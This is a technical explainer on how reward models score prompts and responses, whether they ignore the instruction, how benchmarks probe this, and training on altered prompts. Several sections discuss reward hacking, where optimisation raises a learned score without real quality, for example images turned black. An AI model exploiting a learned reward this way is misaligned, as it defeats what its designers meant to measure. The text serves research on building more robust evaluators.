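# Training reward models to tell the real instruction from altered versions of it

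## How a reward model can ignore the instruction

A reward model takes a request and a response and scores how well the response does what the request asks. The request, or "specification", may be a prompt, an instruction, a caption or a goal. The response, or output, may be a text, an image or an agent's trajectory, which is the record of steps a software agent took towards its goal. Developers use these scores to steer systems that generate text and images. A reward model learns from people's choices between two responses, because nobody can write down a formula for a helpful answer or a good picture, but people can usually say which of two they prefer.

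A reward model scores a response to a prompt, but the score can end up depending on the response alone. The model may favour long answers or pretty pictures whatever the prompt, and still agree with human judges on most of its training data. One remedy is to add near copies of the true prompt to the training data, with a different count, colour, relation or constraint, and train the model to score the response higher under the true prompt than under the copies. How much this can fix depends on what the usual training method leaves undetermined.

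Suppose an image generator produces two candidates for the prompt "two green dogs on a table". One is a sharp, well-lit picture of three green dogs on a table, and the other is a plain, rather flat picture of exactly two. A reward model can easily prefer the first, even though only the second matches the prompt. *Beyond VLM-Based Rewards* (2026) describes this tendency in its own image reward model, which favoured attractive images with a minor mismatch over lower-quality ones that followed the prompt strictly. The model's rewards still correlated positively with prompt alignment overall.

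### Learning a score from comparisons

In the survey *Sailing by the Stars*, Wu (2025) distinguishes scalar reward models, which output a single number, from generative ones, which write a critique. Scalar models are more common, and their scores are easier to use in calculations.

The standard method for text comes from OpenAI's InstructGPT project, described in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022). About 40 contractors ranked between four and nine responses to the same prompt, and any two of them agreed about 73% of the time. The reward model's training set covered 33,000 prompts. A ranking of nine responses yields 36 pairwise comparisons. Each comparison is a shared-prompt pair, which consists of one specification, two outputs, and a label for the output the contractor preferred. Image datasets similarly pair two pictures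 with one caption.

The Bradley-Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons from 1952, turns these labels into a training signal. It assumes that every output has a score and that the gap between two scores fixes the odds of preferring one to the other. For a specification x, a preferred output y₁ and a rejected output y₂,

P(y₁ preferred to y₂ | x) = σ( r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂) ), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

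The Bradley-Terry loss is the negative logarithm of this probability, averaged over all the comparisons in the dataset:

loss = − average of log σ( r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂) ).

Equal scores give a probability of 50% and a loss of 0.69. A gap of 1 in favour of the preferred output gives 73% and 0.31, and a gap of 2 gives 88% and 0.13. Each pair pushes on the gap in proportion to the probability that the reward model still assigns to the wrong answer, so the push shrinks from 0.5 at no gap to 0.12 at a gap of 2. A pair that the reward model already orders with confidence therefore teaches it little more, whatever feature produced the gap. If prettiness alone separates most of the training pairs, little pressure remains to learn counting. Li, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Unsupervised Multimodal Reward Modeling*, derive this exactly for a linear scorer on top of a frozen network. The direction the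 scorer learns comes from the differences between preferred and rejected outputs, each weighted by the probability that the scorer still gets that pair wrong. They conclude more broadly that the choice of comparisons determines what a reward model learns.

### Putting the score to use

The simplest use of a reward model is best-of-N selection. A generator produces N outputs for one specification, the reward model scores them all, and the system keeps the highest-scoring one. The generator does not change.

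Reinforcement learning does change it. The generator, called the policy in this setting, produces an output, the reward model scores it, and an algorithm adjusts the policy so that high-scoring outputs become more likely. Most versions also charge the policy for drifting away from where it began:

maximise: average of r(x, y) − β · KL(policy ‖ starting model).

KL, the Kullback-Leibler divergence, measures how far the policy's distribution over outputs has moved from the starting model's, and β sets the strength of the penalty for moving. Ouyang and colleagues added this penalty to limit over-optimisation of the reward model.

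Reward hacking happens when optimisation raises the reward model's score without raising what its designers meant it to measure. Best-of-N selection, which keeps the highest-scoring of N samples, is enough to produce it. Suppose the reward model scores only how good an image looks. One in twenty of the generator's images is an attractive picture of three dogs, which doesn't match the prompt, and the rest are plain but correct. With one sample, the user gets the wrong picture 5% of the time. With ten samples, there is a 40% chance that at least one is the attractive wrong picture, which is then selected, and with fifty the chance is 92%. The average score rises with N while the images become less faithful to the prompt.

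*MIRA* (2025) reports an extreme case from image generation, in which optimising a reward for darkness produced almost completely black images that left out the white cat in the prompt. The reward was calculated from the image alone, so leaving out the cat did not lower the score.

Some papers define reward hacking more strictly. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) calls a pair of reward functions hackable if some change of policy raises one while lowering the other. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) says hacking occurs when optimising the stand-in reward leaves the true reward lower than a base policy's. A policy whose score rises while its real quality stays the same meets only the looser definition. That definition is more useful for a reward model that ignores part of its input, because wasted optimisation is already a symptom.

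Optimising against a reward model usually improves results at first and then makes them worse. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured this by using a large "gold" reward model in place of human judges. They trained smaller reward models, of 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on 100,000 comparisons labelled by the gold model, then optimised against the smaller models. The gold score rose and then fell, while the smaller model's own score kept climbing. For best-of-N selection, the gold score followed the curve d(p − qd), where d is the square root of the KL divergence and p and q are fitted constants. It peaks at d = p/(2q) and returns to its starting value at d = p/q. They fitted the curve on values of N up to 1,000, and it still held when they extended N to 60,000. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for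 reward optimization*, used a similar setup with a 70-billion-parameter gold model, and their law also accounts for the amount of preference data used to train the reward model.

These curves show that a learned reward fails under strong optimization. They do not distinguish a reward model that ignores the instruction from one that uses it and errs in some other way.

### Three terms, and which of them cancel

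A little algebra does separate them. Let x be the specification and y the output, and write the reward as

r(x, y) = a(y) + h(x) + b(x, y).

The term a(y) is the part of the score that depends only on the output, through qualities such as sharpness, length and polish. The term h(x) depends only on the specification. The term b(x, y) depends on the two together, so it is the only term that can reflect a mismatch between them, such as a picture of three objects when the prompt specifies two.

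Every scoring function can be split this way, though not uniquely. An obvious convention is to compute a(y) by averaging over specifications and h(x) by averaging over outputs, and to assign the remainder to b. In *Information-Theoretic Reward Decomposition for Generalizable RLHF*, Mao, Xu and colleagues (2025) split the reward of text models into a "prompt-free" and a "prompt-related" part. They argue that a plain average over prompts does not correctly measure what the reward model prefers in the response alone. They choose the prompt-free gap between two responses so that, once it is removed, the remaining preference probability averages one half across prompts. The cancellations that follow hold under any convention.

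Take a shared-prompt pair and subtract:

r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂) = [a(y₁) − a(y₂)] + [b(x, y₁) − b(x, y₂)].

The term h(x) cancels because both outputs have the same specification. The Bradley-Terry loss then depends only on the sum of the gap in a(y) and the gap in b. If the gap in a(y) is large enough, the loss is low even when b is zero everywhere.

For example, let a be 3 for the handsome image and 1 for the plain one. Let h be 0.5 for "two green dogs on a table" and 0 for the perturbed alternative "three green dogs on a table". Let b be +m when the number of dogs matches the prompt and −m when it does not, where m measures how strongly the reward model responds to the match.

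| Image and prompt | m = 0 | m = 0.4 | m = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handsome image (three dogs), prompt says two | 3.5 | 3.1 | 2.0 |
| Plain image (two dogs), prompt says two | 1.5 | 1.9 | 3.0 |
| Handsome image (three dogs), prompt says three | 3.0 | 3.4 | 4.5 |
| Plain image (two dogs), prompt says three | 1.0 | 0.6 | −0.5 |

With m = 0, the better-looking image scores 2 points higher under either prompt. On every training pair where people chose the better-looking image and the score gap is similar, this reward model gives their choice a probability of 88%, so it seems accurate even though it doesn't use the prompt.

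Labelling the dog images correctly would not be enough to fix this. If the training data contain this pair, with the plain image marked as preferred, the loss on it is high, 2.13, and training pushes strongly to close the gap. But lowering a(y) for pictures with three animals reduces the loss exactly as well as improving b does, and that reward model then marks down three dogs for the next user, who wanted three. Ruling out the shortcut would require the same two images under both prompts, with opposite labels, which preference datasets rarely contain. Mao and colleagues make the same point for text: the space of possible responses is so much larger than any dataset that different prompts typically come with different pairs of responses, so training can widen the gap within each pair without using the prompt. They also found a published reward model whose gaps stayed centred near their original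 values after the prompts were swapped. For images, Su, Wang and colleagues (2026) observe in *Rethinking Visual Reasoning in Text-to-Image Reward Modeling* that the two pictures in a pair often differ in style, artifacts and correctness all at once, and that even carefully chosen prompts would not help without painstaking control over how the pictures look.

The missing h(x) is harmless in ordinary use. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) shows that adding any function of the prompt to a reward changes neither the preferences it implies nor the best policy under a KL penalty. The highest-scoring of N outputs also stays the same. But h(x) can matter when comparing responses to different prompts. In *Poolwise*, Modrzejewski and Radzikowski (2026) used text reward models to pick the best 30% of a pool of responses to many prompts. When they subtracted from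 each score the model's average score for other responses to the same prompt, which preserves every ranking within a prompt, the helpfulness of the selected set fell by 0.07 to 0.33 points on a scale from 0 to 4 for all six of their main models. They note that when the responses in each training pair share a prompt, h(x) can take almost any value without affecting the loss.

That matters for the remedy. A shared-output pair holds the output fixed and compares two specifications for it, a true one x₁ and an altered one x₂:

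r(x₁, y) − r(x₂, y) = [h(x₁) − h(x₂)] + [b(x₁, y) − b(x₂, y)].

The term a(y) cancels because the picture's beauty counts equally on both sides, so beauty cannot help to pick the right prompt. Su and colleagues, who train image reward models on such pairs, do the same subtraction with two terms, an image-only part and a remainder, and say that the remainder isolates the match between prompt and image. They are right that the image-only part cancels, but their remainder still contains h(x), which does not.

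In the table, at m = 0, the plain image scores 1.5 with its true prompt and 1.0 with the altered one. The reward model therefore gives the true prompt a probability of 62%, entirely because of h. For the handsome image, the true prompt is the one that says "three", so the same half-point difference favors the altered prompt and the true one gets 38%. If each prompt serves equally often as the true version and as the altered one, this difference in h raises the average loss from 0.69 to 0.72. But if something in the wording distinguishes altered prompts from true ones, h(x) alone can lower the loss on every pair.

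Only a crossed comparison removes both terms. It takes the plain image's lead over the handsome one under "two" and subtracts its lead under "three". The result is 4m, which equals 0, 1.6 and 6 in the three columns.

### Two separate questions

In the middle column, where m = 0.4, the reward model picks the true prompt for both images, by 1.3 points for the plain one and 0.3 for the handsome one, so it passes every test with a fixed output. But for the prompt "two green dogs on a table", it still scores the handsome image of three dogs above the plain one, 3.1 to 1.9. In this example, any m above 0.25 is enough to identify the prompts, but the plain image wins only when m exceeds 1, because only then does the penalty for the wrong count outweigh the bonus for looks. A loss on shared-output pairs contains no term that would shrink that bonus. Training may shift a(y) anyway, since one network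 computes all three terms, but the loss does not favour a shift in the helpful direction.

Whether a reward model uses the specification is a separate question from whether using it makes the reward harder to exploit. The first depends on whether b(x, y) responds correctly when the specification changes. The second also depends on the size of b relative to a, and on which outputs an optimiser can reach. A reward model could respond well to prompts and still have a b(x, y) that some odd image inflates, such as a green smear that raises the score for a second dog. Complete safety is not a realistic standard for either kind of model, because Skalse and colleagues prove that, across all stochastic policies, no two reward functions are unhackable with respect to each other unless one of them is constant. "Harder to exploit" therefore has to mean that the score diverges less from the real quality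 under a given amount of optimisation.

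## Measuring whether an evaluator uses the instruction

The obvious way to test whether a reward model uses the instruction is to change the prompt, keep the response and compare the two scores. Researchers have replaced the prompt with a similar or unrelated one, deleted it, or changed a single detail. Some of these tests are much easier to pass than others, so the same reward model can appear to use the instruction in one test and barely use it in another.

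### Swapping one prompt for another

Shen, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *The Trickle-Down Impact of Reward (In-)Consistency on RLHF*, built an early test called Contrast Instructions. Each item has two similar prompts, x₁ and x₂, and the response that people preferred for each, y₁ and y₂. In one item the prompts are about the primary colours in subtractive and in additive colour models. The first answer is cyan, magenta and yellow, and the second is red, green and blue. The test has two measures:

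response consistency = share of items where r(x₁, y₁) > r(x₁, y₂)

instruction consistency = share of items where r(x₁, y₁) > r(x₂, y₁).

Response consistency uses shared-prompt pairs, and instruction consistency uses shared-output pairs. A reward model that ignores the prompt should get about half the items right on response consistency, since y₁ is no more likely than y₂ to be the more polished answer. On instruction consistency it would produce exact ties, which the formula counts as failures.

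Shen and colleagues drew the items from four existing datasets, covering question answering, translation, summarisation and paraphrase. They measured the similarity of prompts with SimCSE, a model that turns sentences into vectors, and kept pairs with a cosine similarity between 0.75 and 0.9. They set the upper limit to exclude prompts that mean the same thing.

Reward models based on LLaMA-7B, one for each dataset, averaged 53.6% on response consistency and 49.4% on instruction consistency, while people scored 82.8% and 81.7%. Two fixes, one using synonyms in training and the other averaging in the scores of similar training examples, raised the models only to 57.3% and 54.1%. The human figures are rough because they come from a majority vote of three of the paper's authors on 100 items, and they suggest that some items have no clear right answer. The models' 49.4% means that any effect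 the prompt had on the score was unrelated to which prompt fitted, not that the prompt had no effect.

The similarity filter gives little control over what differs between the two prompts, so the average includes both items that require attention to detail and items that don't. The colour item depends on noticing one word, while a summarisation item pairs an article about a woman who lost her home in a storm with one about a couple who struggled to conceive.

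These results are now mostly of historical interest. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski ran a related test on six text reward models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, using HelpSteer2, a set of prompts and responses with human ratings. They scored each response under its own prompt x and under four other prompts x′ drawn at random. The mismatch margin is the average fall in score:

margin = average of [r(x, y) − r(x′, y)] / standard deviation of the original scores.

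For five of the six models, the margin was between 3.2 and 3.7 standard deviations, and the true prompt scored higher than all four wrong ones for 94% to 99% of responses, where chance is 20%. For the sixth, Tulu-3, the margin was 1.1 and the true prompt scored highest for 88% of responses. Rewording the true prompt changed scores by only 0.1 to 0.2.

Random prompts are an easy test, so a second test used the most similar prompts in the dataset. Accuracy fell only slightly, to between 88% and 98%, probably because the nearest neighbour among about 500 varied prompts is still a different question. A third test used three related tasks that a language model wrote for each prompt. Margins fell to between 1.1 and 2.6, but the true prompt still beat all three alternatives for 94% to 97% of responses. The items differ from those in Contrast Instructions, so these results don't measure progress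 on that test, but general-purpose text reward models no longer choose between related prompts at random.

Part of a margin can come from h(x), the score a prompt gets regardless of the response. To check for this, Modrzejewski and Radzikowski replaced every response with the same polite, empty reply. The true prompt then won against random prompts about 20% of the time, which is chance. Five of seven models were also at chance (25%) against the related tasks, but the other two scored the true prompt highest 43% and 47% of the time. For those two models, something in the wording of the machine-written prompts lowered the score by itself.

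Formatting also affects the margin. Leaving out the marker that closes the response reduced the margin of Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B from 3.2 to 0.5 and that of URM from 3.3 to 0.3. A tester who overlooked this could easily conclude, wrongly, that a model ignores its prompt.

Ordinary preference accuracy predicts these margins poorly. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski trained two versions of a 1.7-billion-parameter model on the same pairs, one with the Bradley-Terry loss and one to predict the human ratings directly. Both ordered about 75% of held-out pairs correctly, but the margin was 2.0 for the Bradley-Terry version and 2.8 for the version that predicted ratings.

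### How much of the score varies between prompts

Modrzejewski and Radzikowski also report a between-prompt share. Given several responses to each of many prompts, it is the fraction of the variation in scores that lies between prompts rather than among responses to the same prompt:

share = variance between prompts / (variance between prompts + variance within prompts).

On HelpSteer2, the human ratings have a share of −0.01, which is effectively zero (the estimate can be negative), while the six reward models have shares of 0.34 to 0.64. On the older HelpSteer dataset, the human share is 0.26, and the shares for eighteen reward models and language-model judges range from 0.45 to 0.65.

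A high share can come from a(y) as well as from a large h(x), because responses to the same prompt resemble each other in subject, length and style. Replacing every prompt with one fixed instruction makes h(x) constant, but the share on HelpSteer2 was still between 0.44 and 0.59. The share also doesn't show whether a model judges the fit between prompt and response, since changing h(x) alone can move it to almost any value.

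### Deleting the question

Xu, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Models Identify Consistency, Not Causality*, tested four mathematics reward models more directly. They removed the question and left only the worked solution, paired the solution with a question from a different problem, or replaced the numbers in the question with random ones. Measured by absolute change in score, removing the question had the smallest effect and replacing the numbers had the largest, especially on GSM8K, a set of school word problems.

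They also ran best-of-N selection with the altered inputs, using a small Llama model to generate eight solutions per problem. The average accuracy over four sets of problems was as follows.

| Input to the reward model | Accuracy of the selected solution |
|---|---|
| No selection, one solution only | 24.8% |
| Question and solution | 35.2% |
| Solution only | 32.2% |
| Solution with a question from another problem | 24.0% |

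Without the question, the reward model still added 7.4 of the 10.4 points that selection can add. With a stronger generator and sixteen solutions, removing the question lowered the score by less than half a point.

Reward models can do much of their work without the question, but Xu and colleagues' results show that the question has an effect when it is present. A mismatched question eliminated the entire benefit of selection, which could not happen if the models ignored it. Xu and colleagues conclude that reward models mainly judge whether a solution is coherent, and that understanding the question matters less than people assume. A likelier explanation for their performance without the question is that a worked solution usually repeats the numbers and names the quantity it is solving for, so the question adds little. Deleting the question cannot distinguish a model that ignores it from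 one that can reconstruct it.

The changed-number condition is the most similar to the altered instructions used in the remedy, but the absolute change doesn't show whether the score rose or fell. A large change is a good sign only if the score fell. The best-of-N experiments cover deleted and mismatched questions, not changed numbers.

Deletion does far more damage for general questions. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski replaced each prompt with a fixed instruction such as "Please respond." On HelpSteer, they compared responses to the same prompt. With the original prompts, a rise of one standard deviation in the human rating went with a rise of 0.34 to 0.54 standard deviations in the score. With the fixed instruction, the corresponding change was between −0.19 and 0.21, so most of the agreement with human raters was lost. Unlike a worked solution, a chat response often doesn't reveal what the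 user wanted. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski caution that a generic instruction may take a model outside the conditions it was trained for. That concern also applies to deleted questions in mathematics.

### One image, two captions

For images, Su and colleagues used shared-output pairs to test existing reward models, giving each model one picture with a correct caption and an incorrect one. A model is right when it scores the correct caption higher, and guessing would be right 50% of the time. The pairs came from tests of visual reasoning. SugarCrepe adds, replaces or swaps objects and attributes in a true caption to make the incorrect one. In Winoground, both captions use the same words in a different order. WhatsUp tests positions such as "above" and "below", and CVBench and CountBench include counting.

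The table shows some of their results as percentages. CLIP is a general image-text matching model, and the next four are reward models trained on human preferences. The last row is Qwen2.5-VL-7B, the vision-language model that HPSv3's developers started from.

| Model | Human preferences | SugarCrepe, added detail | Winoground | WhatsUp, position | CVBench, counting | Average of eight caption tests |
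|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 57.1 | 89.9 | 55.4 | 48.9 | 57.8 | 68.2 |
| ImageReward | 65.1 | 96.1 | 56.8 | 52.0 | 55.6 | 68.5 |
| PickScore | 61.6 | 81.6 | 54.6 | 50.6 | 52.8 | 63.8 |
| HPSv2 | 65.7 | 91.9 | 54.2 | 50.0 | 56.2 | 66.3 |
| HPSv3 | 66.8 | 79.9 | 66.9 | 85.9 | 62.7 | 76.5 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 56.6 | 98.3 | 83.4 | 97.0 | 70.5 | 89.4 |

HPSv3 is the best of the reward models on average, but it scores well below the model it was trained from. Preference training raised its score for predicting human choices by 10.2 points but lowered its scores by 16.6 points on Winoground, 11 on WhatsUp and 17 to 24 on the three parts of SugarCrepe. The only other gain was 1.2 points on CountBench.

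Su and colleagues describe this as forgetting, which is consistent with the pattern, but the two models also produce their scores differently. HPSv3 has a separate layer that outputs a number. Qwen's score was its probability of answering "Yes" when asked whether this was a good image of the caption. In Su and colleagues' experiments with a smaller model, training that "Yes" probability directly kept most of the visual accuracy but made preference prediction about 2 points worse. Training a separate scoring layer while updating fewer parameters helped only a little. So at least some of the loss seems to depend on how the model turns visual information into a score, and not only on the preference data.

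As with any shared-output pair, a scorer can sometimes pick the true caption from the wording alone. Winoground guards against this by giving each item two images, with each caption true of one of them. A scorer that favors the same caption for both images gets one right and one wrong. SugarCrepe lacks this safeguard because the original caption is always the true one.

To see how a model weighs a correct match against an attractive picture takes cases where the two pull in opposite directions.

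### When the prompt and good looks disagree

In *Attractive Faces Skew Text-to-Image Reward Models and Leaderboards*, Mannering, Huang and Prügel-Bennett (2026) edited 100 face images along 40 attributes, one at a time, and checked which edits went with higher scores. With the caption "a photo of a face", the "attractive" edit had the strongest correlation with the score for four of five preference-trained models: 0.68 for HPSv2.1, 0.64 for PickScore, 0.52 for HPSv3 and 0.49 for MPS. For the fifth, ImageReward, the correlation was 0.30. Several of these models started from CLIP, which showed no such pattern. This suggests that the pattern comes from preference training.

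The effect appeared with an empty caption, with one that named the edited attribute, and with a detailed one written by a language model. Detailed captions tended to weaken the effect, and for ImageReward they removed it. The raters who supply preference data probably share this bias. In one study, 47 participants gave higher ranks to the faces they found more attractive, even when they were told to rank real photographs by image quality.

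This alone does not prove that the models neglect the caption. None of those captions specifies an unattractive face, so a reward model that used the whole caption could still use attractiveness to rank images that fit it equally well. In a more telling test, Mannering and colleagues used the prompt "a photo of an unattractive face" and adjusted the starting noise of several image generators to raise the HPSv2.1 score. With the generator PixArt-α, the average score rose from 0.284 to 0.348, while the attractiveness of the faces, as estimated by a separate classifier on a scale from 0 to 1, rose from 0.15 to 0.87. HPSv2.1 therefore gave higher scores to images that fit the prompt less well.

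Guo, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, found the same conflict in a wider range of pictures. They had a language model rewrite 300 ordinary captions to request things most people dislike in a picture, such as poor lighting or warped shapes. They generated one image from each ordinary caption and one from its rewritten version, then gave both images to each reward model with the rewritten caption. A vision-language model, whose judgements agreed closely with those of human raters, decided which image followed the rewritten caption better.

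HPSv3 chose the right image only 38% of the time, worse than guessing. HPSv2.1 chose correctly 57% of the time, ImageReward 76% and PickScore 85%. CLIP and BLIP, two image-text matching models without preference training, reached 91% and 97%, so the captions were not too hard to understand.

For most of the models, the reported figures are consistent only if the unconventional image was the right answer in about nine pairs out of ten, so a scorer that simply prefers odd pictures would also have high accuracy. The area under the ROC curve, which this imbalance distorts less, still ranks the models in a similar order. Chance is 0.5 on that measure, and HPSv3 gets 0.39, HPSv2.1 0.53 and CLIP 0.81.

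Guo and colleagues then ran a more controlled version with faces. They generated a happy face and edited only the expression, to make it angry, fearful or sad. Under a prompt for the negative emotion, HPSv3 picked the matching face 19% of the time for anger, 32% for fear and 44% for sadness. BLIP picked it 96%, 79% and 95% of the time. Because the edit was meant to change nothing else, differences in general image quality are a less likely explanation for these results.

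HPSv3 therefore does clearly better than chance when choosing between two captions for one image, but worse than chance when choosing between two images if the better-looking one is wrong. The dog example with m = 0.4 had this pattern because the match between prompt and picture affected the score, but too weakly to outweigh the bonus for looks. The same may be true of HPSv3. But the two sets of tests cover different kinds of detail, so HPSv3 may also be worse at recognising anger or bad lighting than at recognising positions.

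### A model that detects the topic but not the detail

A reward model might be able to tell whether a picture shows dogs on a table, but not how many dogs there are. It uses the prompt, but it would still fail a user who asked for two dogs. Only some of the tests would detect this problem.

| Test | Likely result for the topic-only model |
|---|---|
| Unrelated prompts | Passes with a large margin |
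| Between-prompt share | Could take any value |
| Deleted prompt | The score may change a lot, which looks like attention to the prompt |
| Contrast Instructions | Passes the pairs that differ in topic and guesses on the rest |
| One image, two captions | Passes when the caption adds a new object, guesses on counts and positions |
| Unconventional images | Fails, but so would a model that sees the detail and gives more weight to looks |

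Of these tests, only changing one detail of the instruction while keeping the output fixed isolates whether the evaluator uses the instruction. Averaging over many kinds of edit can still hide a failure to use it, so the results have to be separated by type of edit.

The evidence suggests that text reward models have a milder version of this weakness. When Modrzejewski and Radzikowski moved a prompt to a different domain, the Skywork model's margin was 2.7, not far below the 3.4 for random prompts. When they used a sub-question of the original prompt, the margin was 1.2, and across the six models only 69% to 79% of responses scored higher with the original prompt. Some of that drop is legitimate, since a full answer to a question often answers its sub-questions too.

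They also report results on RewardBench 2, a benchmark in which a reward model has to find the best response to a prompt. The Skywork model scored 96% on the part that tests whether responses stay on topic, and 49% on the part with precise constraints, such as avoiding a certain letter. None of the six models scored higher than 49% on the second part. But such constraints are hard to check even for a model that has taken them into account, so a low score may come from poor checking rather than from ignoring the prompt.

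The older image reward models come closest to the topic-only case. ImageReward rejects a caption with an added object or attribute 96% of the time, but when the two captions differ only in where the objects are, it picks the right one 52% of the time.

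## Picking the true prompt out of a set of altered ones

In early 2023, image generators often got simple details wrong. Given the prompt "two green dogs on the table", Stable Diffusion v1.5 might draw the wrong colour or number of dogs. In *Aligning Text-to-Image Models using Human Feedback*, Lee, Liu and colleagues (2023) trained a reward model to recognise such errors and used it to fine-tune the generator. Part of the reward model's training was a task called prompt classification, which was to pick an image's original prompt out of a set that also contained altered versions. Both models are now far out of date, but prompt classification is still the simplest form of training a reward model to tell the real prompt from altered ones.

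### The labelled images

Lee and colleagues built about 2,700 prompts from templates, using nine colours, six numbers, eight backgrounds and 25 objects. Stable Diffusion produced up to 60 images for each prompt, 27,528 in all. People labelled each image "good" if it matched its prompt and "bad" if it didn't, and skipped the unclear cases. Overall, 46.5% were good and 48.5% bad. Stable Diffusion got colours (70% good) and backgrounds (67%) right much more often than counts (34%).

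Because the prompts form a grid, pictures of three dogs can be labelled "bad" under "two dogs" and "good" under "three dogs". A reward model that always marks down pictures of three dogs therefore cannot fit all the labels, which made the data unusually favourable for learning to use the prompt. However, a model could still take a shortcut and lower its error without using the image, by predicting "good" more often for colour prompts than for counting prompts.

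### One training step

The reward model is small. CLIP, the image-text matching model, turns the image and the prompt into two vectors, and a two-layer network turns those into a score between 0 and 1. Training on one image works as follows.

1. Score the image under its original prompt, and take the squared difference between that score and the label (1 for good, 0 for bad).
2. If the label is good, write N − 1 altered prompts by rule. For "red dog", these might be "blue dog" and "green dog".
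3. Score the same image under each altered prompt, with the same network.
4. Divide all N scores by a temperature T and convert them into probabilities with the softmax function.
5. Take the negative logarithm of the original prompt's probability. This is the cross-entropy loss.
6. Multiply that loss by a weight λ, add it to the squared error, and adjust the network to reduce the sum.

Writing y for the image, x₁ for the original prompt and x₂ to x_N for the altered ones, the probability of prompt i and the total loss are

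P(xᵢ | y) = exp( r(xᵢ, y) / T ) / Σⱼ exp( r(xⱼ, y) / T )

total loss = average of (label − r(x₁, y))² + λ · average of −log P(x₁ | y).

The first average covers all the labelled images, and the second covers only the good ones. With a single altered prompt, P(x₁ | y) reduces to σ((r(x₁, y) − r(x₂, y)) / T), which is the Bradley-Terry formula applied to two prompts paired with the same output.

Suppose an image shows two green dogs on a table, and the reward model scores the four prompts below at 0.8, 0.6, 0.5 and 0.1. The table shows the resulting probabilities and the push on each score, meaning the size and direction of the change that would reduce the classification loss fastest.

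| Prompt | Score | Probability, T = 0.2 | Push, T = 0.2 | Probability, T = 2 | Push, T = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two green dogs on a table (original) | 0.8 | 62% | up 1.92 | 29% | up 0.36 |
| Three green dogs on a table | 0.6 | 23% | down 1.13 | 26% | down 0.13 |
| Two blue dogs on a table | 0.5 | 14% | down 0.69 | 25% | down 0.12 |
| Five white cakes in the sea | 0.1 | 2% | down 0.09 | 20% | down 0.10 |

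At T = 0.2, the original prompt has a probability of 0.62 and the loss is 0.48. The push on an altered prompt is its probability divided by T, and the push on the original is one minus its probability, divided by T. The prompt with the wrong count therefore gets most of the correction, because it is the most probable of the altered prompts. The cakes prompt already has a very low probability and gets a push one-twelfth as large.

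Lee and colleagues used a temperature of 2, with λ = 0.5. At that temperature, the loss in the example is 1.24, and it pushes down the score of the prompt with the wrong count only 1.3 times as strongly as that of the prompt with cakes. Scores range from 0 to 1, so even perfect scores of 1, 0, 0 and 0 would give the original prompt a probability of just 35% and a loss of 1.04, compared with 1.39 for four equal scores. The loss therefore keeps separating the original from all the alternatives at a nearly constant rate, with little extra weight on the difficult ones, so what the reward model learns depends heavily on which alternatives the rules produce.

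The pseudocode in the paper's appendix is less strict on this point than the main text. It redraws the count, colour, object and place together at random. With the paper's lists and a prompt that specifies all four, only about one draw in 245 would change exactly one part, and one in 2,160 would change only the count. If the experiments used code that worked this way, nearly all the alternatives were as easy to rule out as the cakes. The pseudocode also names all four parts in every alternative, while 45% of the images came from shorter prompts such as "a green colored dog". For those images, a reward model could pick the original prompt by its form without using the image.

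### What cancels, and what remains untaught

With the score again written as a(y) + h(x) + b(x, y), the image-only term a(y) cancels as it does for a single shared-output pair. The factor exp(a(y)/T) appears in the numerator and in every term of the denominator, which leaves

P(xᵢ | y) = exp( (h(xᵢ) + b(xᵢ, y)) / T ) / Σⱼ exp( (h(xⱼ) + b(xⱼ, y)) / T ).

A larger bonus for the picture's looks would raise all four scores equally. In the table, the pushes on those scores at T = 0.2 are +1.92, −1.13, −0.69 and −0.09, which add up to zero apart from rounding, so they have no net effect on the bonus. Only the squared error acts on it, and it will preserve the bonus if good-looking images were labelled good more often.

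This cancellation is exact when the bonus is added to the final score. But Lee and colleagues' network ends in a sigmoid function, which squeezes its output into the range from 0 to 1. If the network adds a bonus before that step, all the scores move towards 1 and the gaps between them shrink. For example, a bonus of 2 would turn scores of 0.8 and 0.6 into 0.97 and 0.92. The classification loss penalizes this, but only because the prompts have become harder to tell apart.

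Training must be restricted to good images because the loss treats the original prompt as the correct answer. If the prompt was "two green dogs" and the generator drew three, the original prompt is false and the alternative "three green dogs" is true. Training the model to pick the original would teach it to miscount. Of the counting images, 61% were bad, so this would happen often. The pseudocode doesn't filter out bad images, but random redraws would limit the damage, since "two green dogs" still describes three green dogs better than "five white cakes in the sea" does.

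Using only good images also limits what the reward model can learn from the loss. A bad image contributes only a label of 0, with no information about what was wrong with it. An altered prompt has no target score and only has to score below the original. The loss never compares two images, so it does not directly train the model to choose between them, as best-of-N selection requires. It also covers only the kinds of detail that the rules change. Lee and colleagues' prompts did not include relations such as "to the left of", artistic styles or lettering.

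### What the loss improved

Lee and colleagues tested the reward model by giving it two images for the same prompt and checking whether it scored the one people preferred higher. Leaving out prompt classification lowered accuracy both for familiar prompts and for prompts about objects absent from the training data. The full model reached about 80% accuracy on the second group. It was also more accurate than CLIP's similarity score.

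This result is more interesting than another test with a fixed image would have been, because it shows a benefit on comparisons that the classification loss never makes. Better use of the prompt evidently helped the model rank images too. But the raters were judging how well the images matched the prompt, so the experiment doesn't show that prompt classification can overcome a preference for attractive pictures, which is the harder problem for models trained on general human preferences.

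Lee and colleagues then fine-tuned Stable Diffusion to make high-scoring images more likely. They weighted each generated image by its reward, and added ordinary training on 625,000 images from the web to preserve quality. Nine people compared sets of images from the original and fine-tuned generators on 120 prompts, half of them with new objects. In 50% of comparisons, at least seven of the nine thought the fine-tuned generator's images matched the prompt better. For counting prompts with familiar objects, 69% of votes favoured the fine-tuned generator and 12% the original.

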